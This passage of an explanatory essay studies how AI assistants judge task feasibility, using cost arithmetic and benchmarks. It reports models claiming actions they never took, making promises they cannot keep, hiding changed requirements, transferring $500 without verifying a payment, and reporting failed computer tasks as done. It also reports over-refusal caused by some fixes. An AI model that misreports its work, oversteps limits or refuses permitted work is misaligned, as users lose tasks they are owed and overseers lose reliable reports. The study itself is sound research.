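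A developer may be unable to say how many minutes a wrong stop wastes. She can instead set a maximum risk and accept as many tasks as possible within it, or set a minimum coverage and make risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that the best policy under either approach has the same form as Chow's, which accepts a task if its expected loss is below a threshold. A developer who sets a maximum risk is still deciding how many wrong stops to allow in return for fewer failures, even if she never estimates the time each one wastes.

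### Which checks to run, and in what order

A check is useful only if its result could change what the assistant does. Decision theorists call the expected benefit the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. It equals the expected value of the best action after learning the answer, minus the value of the best action available now. The check is worth making if this difference is greater than its cost.

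In the running example, an assistant without a check should accept every request. Its users then lose an average of 4 minutes per request (20% of 20), compared with 48 if it declined everything (80% of 60). A perfect check would save those 4 minutes, so no check used to decide whether to decline can save more. The check with 10% false alarms has no value for this decision because the assistant would do better to ignore its result. Almost all of the check's 2.1-minute loss comes from acting on that result.

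The same reasoning applies to questions about the user's wishes. Suppose a question about the order of chapters takes the user 4 minutes to answer and improves her family history as much as 5 minutes of her own editing would. If the book is certainly possible, the assistant should ask the question. If there is a 20% chance that the book is impossible, the expected benefit falls to 4 minutes, which only equals the time she spends answering. A feasibility check that takes her a few seconds should therefore come first.

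Dong and colleagues had two language models estimate these values for themselves while playing guessing games, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. All four tasks ended in a choice the agent could make, such as a diagnosis or a purchase, so the experiments tested questions about what users wanted, not whether the task was possible. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) scores such questions by using a solver to calculate how much worse the plan could be if a fact stays unknown. Its tests include facts that leave the plan unchanged, to see whether agents waste questions on them.

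When an assistant has several worthwhile checks, any one of which can stop the task, and their results are independent, it should start with the check that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of stopping the task. Suppose two neighbouring checks have costs k₁ and k₂ and chances r₁ and r₂ of stopping the task. Running the first one first costs k₁ + (1 − r₁)·k₂ on average, because the second is needed only if the first finds no problem. The opposite order costs k₂ + (1 − r₂)·k₁. The first order has the lower average cost when k₁/r₁ is less than k₂/r₂, so swapping neighbours until no swap lowers the cost sorts the whole list by this ratio. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) uses the same argument to find the one faulty part in a machine.

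For the family history, the checks might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Check | Time | Chance of stopping the task | Time divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the assistant be able to act on Friday? | 1 second | 30% | 3.3 seconds |
| Does it have an email tool? | 1 second | 10% | 10 seconds |
| Will all the relatives fit within the printer's page limit? | 30 seconds | 5% | 600 seconds |
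| Do a few sample pages come out correctly? | 300 seconds | 40% | 750 seconds |

The sample pages are the most likely to reveal a problem, but they come last because they take so long. In this order the checks take 200 seconds on average, compared with 319 in the reverse order.

The rule needs accurate numbers, which an assistant will rarely have. Databases use the rule to decide which filter to apply first, and *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) calls the problem solved only when the costs and probabilities are known exactly. Small errors may matter little, though. For example, swapping the last two checks in the table adds less than two seconds.

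The first two checks probably aren't independent either, since a basic chat window may lack both a scheduler and an email tool. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reports that the ordering problem becomes NP-complete when results are dependent, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Four checks have only 24 possible orders, so the assistant could compare them all.

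### Why not just try the task?

For many requests, the assistant should attempt the task and see what happens, because computing is cheap. If a user wants a file converted to another format, the assistant can try it in seconds without asking her anything, and she can discard a bad result. Catching a failure early would save her almost nothing, so a check could only add delay and wrong refusals. An attempt is also better evidence than a forecast of whether the assistant can do the task.

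Many of the actions agents take seem to be reversible. When Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But that figure is for single actions, and a long task may contain hundreds. Emailing the family history is irreversible, so the assistant should at least inspect the file first.

The price of computing is a weak reason for caution when each run costs only a few cents. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents working on code use about a thousand times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a chat about code. But the runs that Liang and colleagues priced at $28.44 in total cost about seven cents each, and few users would want an assistant to decline a useful task to save that amount.

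Failed attempts cost more than successful ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared four coding agents on bugs that required changes in several places. Failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones and took longer. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight models failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. They suggest that models can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task and stop. The extra cost and time matter most to a company that runs thousands of attempts, or to a user who is waiting for the result.

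The objection fails when the assistant needs the user's help before it can try the task. It cannot make the family history until the user has chosen the branches and scanned the photographs, and by then she has spent the evening that an early check might have saved. The assistant can still try a small part first, such as two pages with stand-in pictures and captions, but that trial has to include whatever is most likely to go wrong. ChatGPT's sample page of *Moby-Dick* had placeholder text instead of pictures, so it gave the PC Gamer reporter no evidence that ChatGPT could illustrate the book.

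Trying the task is also a useful check only if someone can tell whether the attempt succeeded. A programmer can often run tests, but a family history may look finished and still give the wrong birthplace for a great-grandmother. The assistant's own review may not help much. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that agents' forecasts before an attempt tended to separate successes from failures better than their standard reviews afterwards, although the differences were not always significant. If the assistant can't find its own mistakes, the user has to read the whole family history to look for them, which takes her time even if the attempt used little computing.

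## Can feasibility be judged before the user's preferences are known?

An assistant can often judge the feasibility of only part of a request before it knows what the user wants. The feasibility of many tasks depends on details the user has not yet supplied, and this is the most serious objection to checking feasibility first.

In the family-history example, the assistant does not know at first whether the book will cover 30 relatives or 150, or how many pages the printer accepts. If it judges feasibility at that point, it has to guess, and it may turn away a user who wanted only 30 relatives or accept a book that is too long to print.

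An assistant can judge feasibility before it knows the user's preferences if those preferences can't change the answer. If the task is impossible however the user fills in the details, the assistant can say so at once. If it is possible in every case, there is nothing more to check. The assistant needs to ask only when some versions are possible and others are not, and then only about the details that determine which are possible. For example, it should ask early about the number of relatives, but it can ask about the tone of the writing later.

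The same reasoning applies to reliability limits, using probabilities. Suppose an assistant completes 95% of 20-page books but only 15% of 200-page ones, and declines tasks with less than a 25% chance of success. It should ask about length before anything else, because the answer determines whether it accepts the task. If it completed 60% of the long books, it might warn a user who wanted one, but it would not decline.

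### Three policies

An assistant could ask all its questions and then check feasibility, or check once and then ask. It could also alternate by checking what it can, asking only questions whose answers could change its conclusion, and checking again.

Suppose 1,000 users would each have a 20-minute planning conversation (the numbers here are invented). For 100 of them, the task is impossible whatever they answer, because the assistant lacks a tool it needs. For another 100, the details they give make the task impossible, and three minutes of questions would reveal this. Assume for now that the assistant always judges feasibility correctly from what it knows.

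| Policy | Minutes lost when a tool is missing | Minutes lost when details rule the task out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then check | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Check once, then ask | 0 | 2,000 or more | 2,000 or more |
| Alternate | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The middle row says "or more" because an assistant that never checks again discovers the problem only when the work fails.

Alternating may put the questions that decide feasibility in an awkward order, such as asking about page limits before the user has explained what the book is for. In the example, 900 users go on to answer questions after the first check, and alternating saves at least 1,700 minutes in total compared with checking once. If the awkward order adds more than about two minutes for each of them, that saving may disappear.

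Real checks also make mistakes, and repeating them adds more. Three independent checks that each wrongly stop 5% of feasible tasks would together wrongly stop about 14%. In the earlier example, checking early no longer helped once the check wrongly stopped 5.6% of feasible tasks. An assistant that alternates should therefore decline only when it has a firm reason, such as a missing tool, and warn the user when it is less certain.

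### Is feasibility the first step or the easiest?

A framework from Meta seems at first to support checking before asking. D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPTS*, describe what agents should be able to do for their users. They divide disambiguation, the ability to work out what the user is asking for, into five tiers:

1. judging whether the agent's type of body or software makes the task possible
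2. judging whether the agent can do it with what it can observe and the actions it can take
3. noticing that an instruction lacks required information
4. questioning the user until the goal is fully specified
5. asking for information during the work, when a need for it arises

D'Oro and colleagues present their framework as a set of competence tiers, though it looks like a procedure. An agent reaches a tier only if it also does well on tests of every tier below it, and higher tiers involve more ambiguity and more active work to resolve it. The framework deliberately leaves open how an agent should approach a task, so an agent could reach the fourth tier and still ask all its questions before checking anything.

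The top tier comes closest to alternating. At that level, an agent may start from incomplete instructions and ask questions when it needs to, or go back to the user when something changes. For example, if an airline's website is down, the agent has to ask which other airline she would accept.

ADEPTS also separates hard limits from reliability limits. Its two feasibility tiers concern impossible tasks, which the agent should refuse. It puts predicting whether an attempt will succeed in the top two of five tiers on a separate ladder, for evaluation. This fits the earlier point that tools are easier to check than reliability. The framework's designers ranked the tiers by judgement and did not test the ranking. Even the best model in the missing-tool experiment by Cheng and colleagues sometimes went ahead, so the bottom of the ladder may be harder than it looks.

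### Checking between questions

In *Ask-before-Plan*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2024) built a travel assistant that alternates between asking the user questions and checking feasibility. To test it, they took complete travel requests, deleted some details and changed others to values that the travel database could not satisfy. In one example, six people want a five-day trip on a budget of $2,401, but the cheapest version costs $2,642. The request doesn't say where they are leaving from, so the assistant has to ask before it can tell that the budget is too small. The 1,000 test conversations contained 1,800 problems, of which about a third were infeasible details and the rest were missing ones.

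The system has three parts. The first queries the database using what the user has said so far. The second uses the results and the conversation to decide whether to ask a question, such as whether the user would change her destination because there are no flights on her chosen date. These two parts alternate until nothing remains to clarify, and then the third writes the plan. The questions follow a fixed order based on which details depend on others.

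A trained version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, decided correctly whether to ask in 99.4% of turns when given correct database results, compared with 76.8% when it had only the conversation. When the system had to make its own database queries, the figure was 97.3%. Database access did not help every model this much. GPT-3.5, prompted with both the conversation and the database results, was right only 47% of the time, so a model may need training to use the results of its checks.

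The database queries took about 14 seconds per conversation and required nothing from the user. The users were simulated, though, with scripted answers, so the results don't show how real travellers would react to the interruptions.

The final plans were far worse than the questions. Only one in 1,000 of the plans GPT-3.5 wrote met every requirement. Current models would probably do much better, but the gap matters for designing a feasibility check. The system checked whether flights existed and whether the budget was large enough, but not whether its own planner could produce a valid plan. A user could have answered every question, agreed to every change and still received a plan that didn't work.

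### When the user's wishes conflict

When requirements conflict, the assistant needs to know which one matters least to the user, and that is a question about preferences.

*AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) studied this with about 120 simulated car searches. Each user has two or four extra requirements, such as a maximum price or a minimum model year, and no car in the catalogue meets all of them. Kurmaz gave each requirement a random weight and had GPT-5 describe a user with those priorities. The assistant has to question this user, discover that nothing matches, and drop the requirement with the lowest weight.

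A baseline that looked for any workable change always recommended a car, but dropped the right requirement in only 0 to 22% of cases, depending on the model and the set of searches. In one set, dropping any one of the four requirements would have produced a match, so a random choice would have been right 25% of the time, but the baseline was right at most 10%. Models that weighed the requirements after reading the whole conversation did better, choosing the right one in 22.5 to 42.5% of cases.

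Training one small model on such cases raised its accuracy from 40% to 56%, but that is only from 10 to 14 of 25 test searches, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Some of the errors may also matter little. The weights are random, so two requirements can be almost equally important to a user, and she would hardly mind if the assistant dropped the wrong one.

Kurmaz wants assistants to infer users' priorities so that they don't have to keep asking. But even if an assistant guesses correctly 56% of the time, nearly half of users would lose something they valued more than what it kept. If the loss is substantial, such as leaving fifty relatives out of a family history, the assistant should ask. It can still offer its guess as a suggestion for the user to accept or correct.

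Current assistants differ in whether they mention conflicts. In *AgentHabit*, 18 models each attempted 86 everyday tasks three times with a simulated user. Most GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered a feasible alternative, although some smaller ones did so less consistently. Qwen models more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear, and Google's models did so especially often. Users of these models may not find out that their wishes conflicted until they read the result closely.

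### How long a question can wait

An assistant that alternates leaves some questions until later. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such delays in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They ran agents on 84 task variants with missing information, each under seven conditions, for more than 6,000 runs in total. In one condition the agent had the full instructions, and in another it never received the missing part. In the other five, a simulated user volunteered the information when the agent was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through its expected number of actions.

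The table gives results for two of the three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that take 6 to 20 actions with various tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has software repairs that can take more than 100 actions. "Goal" means the agent did not know exactly what to deliver, and "input" means it did not know which data to use. Each score is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Never given | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
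|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as having it from the start (0.80), but by 70% the benefit was gone. These tasks are so short that 10% means the first or second action. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input details keep their value until about halfway. The table supports this only weakly, because most of the gain on MCP-Atlas was gone by 30%.

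Their claim that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none holds for input details on MCP-Atlas but not for software repairs, where information helped even when it arrived 90% of the way through. On the third benchmark, which simulates office work, agents succeeded at most 29% of the time even with full instructions, and the timing of clarification made no clear difference. Each row of the table pools only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences within a row mean little.

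The experiment removed information but left the agent's tools in place, so it can't show when an agent should check its own abilities. It also measures delay from the agent's first action, and a planning conversation normally ends before then. The results support asking about the goal before work starts. A feasibility check also requires this, because the assistant can't assess a task it has misunderstood. The assistant can probably wait longer to ask which folder holds the photographs.

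In 300 sessions of simulated office work, Gulati and colleagues let agents decide whether and when to ask questions, and few asked early. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically around the midpoint, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently.

### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* states that an assistant should say explicitly when an instruction is beyond its capabilities. It should then attempt the remaining instructions, or refuse if it has no way to proceed. For the family history, the assistant would make the book after saying that it cannot send the email.

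That rule applies to every response, so on a strict reading the assistant should mention the missing email tool in its first reply, which it can do only if it has already checked. The rule does not set an order between admitting limits and asking questions. The same document recommends clarifying questions "as appropriate", to avoid pursuing the wrong goal.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is built around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. That seems to cover reliability limits, whereas the 2025 rule on instructions the assistant cannot fulfil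 fits hard limits better.

Mowshowitz (2026), comparing the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writes that the model should seek clarification as needed and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. A user about to spend an evening scanning photographs for a book that will probably fail is arguably in that position.

Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue. A rule could specify when to disclose a limit, whereas a model guided mainly by character has to infer that the user's time is at stake. The larger GPT and Claude models handled conflicting requirements similarly in AgentHabit, so the difference in approach does not seem to change behaviour much in such cases.

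Models also don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* tested older models against their developers' published guidelines, using each developer's own model as the judge. Anthropic's models complied about 82% of the time and OpenAI's about 76%.

### The family history under the alternating policy

Suppose the assistant checks its tools first, since that takes seconds, and finds that it has neither an email tool nor a way to act on Friday. It says so in its first reply and asks whether the user is willing to download the file herself. If she needs the book to arrive without doing anything, the conversation ends there, and she has lost about a minute. In this case, she says a download is fine.

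The assistant now asks only about details that could still rule the book out: how many relatives she wants to include, whether each needs a full page, and how many pages the printer can take. She wants 150 relatives with a page each, and the limit is 100 pages.

It judges feasibility again and finds the book impossible as described. It explains the conflict and suggests putting two relatives on each page, which would take 75 pages, or 87 with a title page for each of the twelve chapters. She agrees, except that her four grandparents must keep full pages. That brings the total to 89, which still fits. If the assistant had guessed at her priorities, it might have given the grandparents half pages too.

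The remaining doubt is whether the assistant can produce a long illustrated file without mistakes. It asks her for two photographs, which take a few minutes to scan, and makes two finished pages. Two good pages don't prove that 89 will come out right, so it also assembles a full-length draft by repeating the same photographs. This uses computing time but doesn't take any of her time. If captions end up on the wrong pages, it can warn her before she scans the rest, and she can decide whether to continue, choose a shorter book or take the job to a designer.

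If the draft works, the assistant asks about tone and chapter titles, and the user spends her evening scanning photographs. When the assistant receives the scans, it checks their resolution before laying out any pages. She may then have to rescan some photographs or accept smaller pictures.

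## Do assistants know which tools and abilities they have?

An assistant's configuration determines whether it has an email tool or a scheduler, so hard limits such as a missing tool should be easy to identify when it checks whether it can do a task. Small models still often get these limits wrong. The strongest models do much better, although some sometimes go ahead without a tool that the task requires.

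One likely cause is the text that models learn from. Much of it describes other systems, such as voice assistants that set alarms and help desks where a colleague calls back, and none of it describes the deployment a model will end up in. The developer's instructions provide only some of the missing information, because they usually list the tools but leave out whether the assistant will run again after its reply.

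During training, developers may also reward models for plausible answers more than for admitting failure. Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026) suggest this in *CAR-bench*, a test of in-car assistants, and add that human raters reinforce the problem when they don't notice what an answer leaves out. The researchers drew this explanation from earlier work and did not test it.

### Promises that nothing can keep

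The most detailed evidence comes from Tang and colleagues' October 2026 study of empty commitments, which are promises the assistant already cannot keep when it makes them. Anyone who knows the assistant's configuration can spot one in a single reply, whereas with an ordinary broken promise the user has to wait to find out that nothing happened.

The third kind of empty promise, after the capability and temporal failures described earlier, is an agentive failure, in which the assistant promises that somebody else will act ("A colleague will call you back") but has no way to ask anyone. The researchers also counted two related errors as failures. An assistant may say it has set a reminder when it hasn't, or it may promise a reminder and never call the reminder tool it has.

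They assembled 293 requests that invite such promises: 93 for reminders and 50 each for watching for an event, arranging a callback, delivering something later and remembering something for next time. They took 140 from voice commands and customer-support messages and wrote the other 153 from templates. They also searched two large collections of chatbot conversations but found no usable requests.

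Each model answered every request in five setups. The table shows the share of replies that failed when the developer's instructions included nothing about the runtime, averaged over four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Setup | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools (clock, calculator, document search) | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
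| Basic tools and a way to pass cases to human staff | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, they made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies and reported an action that had never happened in another 8.7%. In 41.2%, they honestly declined or told the user how to get the result without their help. So they could respond correctly, but not reliably. Ministral 3 failed most often (59.7%) and Qwen3.5 least often (35.5%).

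Adding a tool prevented only the failures it addressed. With a scheduler, almost no promises failed because of timing, but about a third still needed something else the assistant lacked, such as email. With a memory tool, most promises failed because the assistant would not be running when it had to act.

These figures are for models told only that they are a helpful assistant. The researchers also had the models play a support agent for an energy company. With no tools, 27.3% of the promises they made as the support agent were promises that someone else would act, compared with 1.3% as the general assistant. The models couldn't contact anyone in either case, so the difference came from the role. This fits the idea that models repeat what people in a role usually say, although they failed less often overall as the support agent (30.6%).

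In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies when it had no tools and declined in 81.6%. It never falsely claimed to have done something in any setup.

### How far to trust the figures

GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge. It first picked out every promise about the future without seeing which tools the assistant had, so that the setup could not influence what it counted as a promise. Fixed rules then checked whether the setup provided what each promise required and whether the assistant had made the tool call needed to keep it, though the judge decided a few unusual cases. Finally, GPT-6.1 Sol answered five yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it declined the request, and a program combined the results into one label.

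To check the pipeline, two people labelled 300 replies. On the 100 that both labelled, they agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The pipeline's labels matched theirs 77% of the time (kappa 0.70). It flagged 92% of the replies they considered failures, but about three in ten of its flags were false alarms, often honest refusals or clarifying questions. After correcting for these, Tang and colleagues estimate that the 45.9% figure should be at least 31.5%.

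All the labelled replies came from the four open models, so these checks don't show how fairly GPT-6.1 Sol graded itself. If its true failure rate were 31.5%, it would have had to miss about six in seven of its own failures. The gap is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Empty commitments were far rarer in a separate sample of about 49,000 replies from 2023 and 2024 by ChatGPT models without tools, so the failure rate of nearly half doesn't apply to conversations in general. The researchers ran the pipeline on the 6,569 replies that contained phrases such as "I'll" or "I've set", and on a random 1,994 of the others. After a human check of the flagged cases, they estimated about 0.4 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. Users at the time seldom asked a chatbot to do anything later, but more probably will as assistants gain schedulers and memory.

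### Three fixes and what they cost

The simplest fix is to tell the model about its runtime. The researchers added a short paragraph of facts, such as that the model runs only when the user sends a message, without advice about what to do. The second fix is a card of instructions telling the model to call the right tool immediately, never to promise a later action it has not scheduled, and to say plainly when no tool can do what the user wants. The third is to run the pipeline on each reply before the user sees it and have the model rewrite any reply the pipeline flags.

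The table shows the change in percentage points compared with no fix. The last column shows over-refusal as a share of the requests the assistant could have carried out.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Over-refusal, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Card of instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

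When the assistant had no tools, describing the runtime in the developer's instructions lowered the failure rate to 25.0%. Missing information therefore explains a good part of the problem, but the remaining failures occurred even though the instructions explicitly said that the assistant could not act later. When the assistant had a scheduler, the same kind of description did not lower the failure rate.

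With a scheduler, the assistant could carry out 193 of the 293 requests. Out of every 100 requests overall, the card therefore prevented about four failures and caused about six wrong refusals. The card could still be worthwhile for reminders, because a user who is refused can set an alarm on her phone, while one who trusts a promise the assistant can't keep may miss her appointment. For tasks with no easy substitute, the card seems to do more harm than good.

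Checking replies and rewriting the flagged ones worked better. With a scheduler, it prevented about twelve failures per 100 requests and caused less than one wrong refusal. But it raised over-refusal by 5 points in the memory setup, and the checker has to run on every reply. The gain may also be overstated, because the same pipeline flagged the replies and graded the rewritten versions. Some of the apparent improvement must come from honest replies that the pipeline wrongly flagged, then passed after the model reworded them.

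No fix reliably got the models to use the scheduler they had. Rewriting the reply makes it more honest, but the user still doesn't get the reminder the scheduler could have set.

### From impossible requests to missing tools

Earlier tests asked about abilities that no language model had. In *Defining Boundaries*, the 2024 benchmark described earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested four models. GPT-4 had the highest AUROC, at 0.965, and GPT-3.5 had the lowest, at 0.858. GPT-4's score barely changed when it answered the request before giving its confidence. GPT-4 had written the benchmark's requests, which might have helped it, but it still scored 0.941 on a set written by GPT-3.5.

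A model could do well on that benchmark just by knowing what text-only systems were generally like in 2024. Newer tests remove something the task needs and check whether the agent notices.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses two versions of this test, built around 296 tools. In one, the model gets a question that needs a tool, such as what time it is in a named village, but has no tools. In the other, it has only an irrelevant tool. The paper argues that training models to reason better makes them invent tools more often.

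Letting a model reason for longer before it answers may have the opposite effect. In CAR-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled missing abilities correctly in all three trials on 41% of tasks with reasoning on and 32% with it off. These results don't necessarily conflict, because extra training changes the model itself, unlike extra reasoning time.

CAR-bench simulates a driver talking to an in-car assistant that has 58 tools and 19 rules to follow. In 90 of the tasks, Kirmayr and colleagues removed a tool, one of a tool's settings or the information a tool should return. The assistant passed if it admitted that it could not do what the driver asked. GPT-5, the best model, passed all three trials on 60% of these tasks and at least one trial on 82%, so it often recognised a limit in one conversation and missed it in another. (The scores are somewhat too low, because the simulated driver alone caused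 the failures on eight of the tasks.)

The models also failed in different ways. GPT-4.1 invented a successful action in about 40% of the failures that the researchers examined. GPT-5 more often omitted any mention of a step it could not carry out, such as a weather check that the rules required. This omission is harder for a user to notice because most of what the assistant reports is true.

Newer models do better. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed all three trials on 73.5% of the tasks with a missing ability. The comparison with GPT-5 is approximate because the task set seems to have grown slightly since GPT-5 was tested.

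One of their examples shows why admitting a limit is only part of a good answer. A driver whose windows are fogging up asks the assistant to close them and turn on the defroster. The rules require the assistant to raise the fan speed before turning on the defroster, but the researchers had removed the fan control. GPT-5.5 turned on the defroster anyway and told the driver it was on, without mentioning the fan. When given written guidelines that a model had drawn up from past successes and failures, it closed the windows, explained that the fan control was missing and left the defroster off. The benchmark counts only the second response as correct. A driver who can't see the road might prefer the first, provided the assistant had told him about the fan.

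With these guidelines, GPT-5.5 passed all three trials on 94.5% of the tasks in the full benchmark, but Wu and colleagues had used those same tasks to write the guidelines. On 30 hidden tasks, the guidelines raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 50% to 70%. Both results cover ordinary and ambiguous requests as well as requests that require missing abilities.

A model could pass tests like these by declining too readily. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by giving agents pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. An agent scores on a pair only if it goes ahead with one task and either declines the other or asks for clarification, so an agent that declines everything scores zero.

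When a tool needed for the task was missing, 17 models scored an average of 67%, ranging from 38.0% for GPT-4o to 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This was the easiest of the benchmark's eight kinds of problem, compared with an average of 33% on tasks with conflicting requirements. In pairs where they correctly went ahead when the tool was available, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, never went ahead when it was missing. Each kind of problem had only 30 to 39 pairs, so these models may still make this mistake occasionally.

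Agents sometimes acted even after recognising that they lacked a tool. In one task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that they had no tool to verify a payment, then transferred $500 anyway. Liu and colleagues found that models better at completing tasks were not meaningfully better at declining them. They tested models available by May 2026, so today's best models may do better.

These results look more encouraging than those from the missing-tool experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which the best model chose to go ahead 23.5% of the time. The two tests used different tasks and models, so a developer can't assume that the rates from either apply to her own assistant.

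### Agents that operate a computer

When an agent operates a desktop computer with a mouse, keyboard and screen, its list of tools shows few of its limits. The agent may fail because a program lacks the feature the user wants or because a file does not exist. OSWorld, a widely used benchmark for such agents, includes some tasks that are impossible for reasons like these.

The system in *CURA* runs a feasibility gate before the planner described earlier starts work. The gate is a language model that can read files, inspect windows and search the web but can't change anything. On 361 OSWorld tasks, it stopped 20 of the 27 impossible ones and none of the 334 possible ones.

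The same model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, also executed the plans. It had an explicit way to report failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls, even on the seven impossible tasks that had passed the gate. Of 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success. In one, the model wrote that it "should declare the task as infeasible" and then reported the task as done. The gate had already removed the impossible tasks that were easiest to recognise, so results from the two roles aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a model may give a more useful answer about feasibility when asked before it starts than when it has to raise the problem while working.

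The formula in the section on costs gives a saving of about 1.1 minutes per request if an early catch by the gate saves 20 minutes and wrongly stopping a possible task wastes an hour. This excludes the cost of running the gate. The gate stopped none of 334 possible tasks, so its true false-alarm rate is unlikely to be above about 0.9%, though it may not be zero. At 0.9%, the gate would still save about 0.6 minutes per request. Both estimates of time saved assume that about one in 13 tasks is impossible, as in OSWorld.

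OSWorld agents may also get more help with impossible tasks than agents in ordinary use. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reproduces the instructions its researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the benchmark. These instructions list reasons a task might be impossible, including contradictory requirements, and specify the exact word to output in that case. Users seldom mention that their request might be impossible, so a developer who wants the same behaviour would have to put similar guidance in the assistant's standing instructions.

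### What a fixed rule can check

Since agents so often misreport their own work, a developer might prefer a check that doesn't depend on the model's self-reports. For many hard limits, an ordinary program can compare the task's requirements with the assistant's configuration. The table adapts the rules that Tang and colleagues used to grade promises.

| What the task needs | What the program looks for |
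|---|---|
| An action at a later time | A scheduler or reminder tool |
| A response to an outside event | A scheduler that can wait for events |
| Memory of this conversation in a later one | A tool that saves to lasting memory |
| An action by another person | A tool for passing cases to staff |
| An email, text message, phone call or file transfer | A tool for that channel |

The same approach works for fixed numerical limits, such as the largest file a tool accepts, and for settings that a tool lacks.

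In practice, the program still needs a language model to work out what the task requires. When people and the pipeline had identified the same promise, the rules agreed with the people 83% of the time on whether the assistant could keep it, and 98% of the time on whether the assistant had made the necessary tool call. Finding the promises was harder, and the pipeline missed about three in ten of the replies that contained one. A program that checks requests would probably make similar mistakes when users only imply what they need.

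A missing tool also doesn't always make the task impossible. An assistant without a scheduler might file a ticket asking a staff member to send the reminder, and Tang and colleagues treated such cases as partly feasible. An agent that controls a web browser could send email through the user's webmail without an email tool. Fixed rules therefore suit an assistant with a few specific tools better than one that can operate a whole computer, because they could make the second assistant refuse many tasks it can do.

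A tool may not work even if the assistant has it. The user's login may have expired, or the tool may return nothing, as in some CAR-bench tasks. A program can catch some of these problems with a harmless test call, such as opening the mailbox without sending anything, but it can't detect reliability limits.

A developer can use fixed rules for the clear cases and a model for the rest. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant that works this way. Before each action, fixed checks look for violations. The assistant must accept firm findings, but a language model can confirm or dismiss advisory ones. In a feasibility check, having no scheduler could be a firm finding, while having no email tool could be advisory if the agent has a browser.

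Such rules can prevent wrong refusals as well as false promises. In the Reddit complaint, the agent said it could not send email, but a program that read the agent's list of tools would have found its Gmail connection.

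## Can models predict whether they will succeed at a task?

To judge whether it can produce an 89-page illustrated file correctly, an assistant has to predict its own success, which current models do poorly. Almost all the models researchers have tested greatly overestimate how often they will succeed. Most give a somewhat higher chance of success to tasks they go on to complete, but the difference is usually too small to use in deciding whether to accept a particular request.

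Most of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can run tests to find out whether the model succeeded.

### Forecasts on short tasks

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, they showed models 1,140 short Python tasks and asked them to estimate, as a percentage, their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The models then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, the working-out many models do before they reply, because a model could have used it to solve the task before giving its forecast.

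Every model overestimated its success rate, even though they were told that failing after a favourable forecast would be "a very costly mistake". Most models were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, as measured by AUROC. More capable Llama and GPT models forecast no better than weaker ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and had higher AUROCs than weaker ones, but the weaker ones had started low, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

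### Nine contracts for a dollar each

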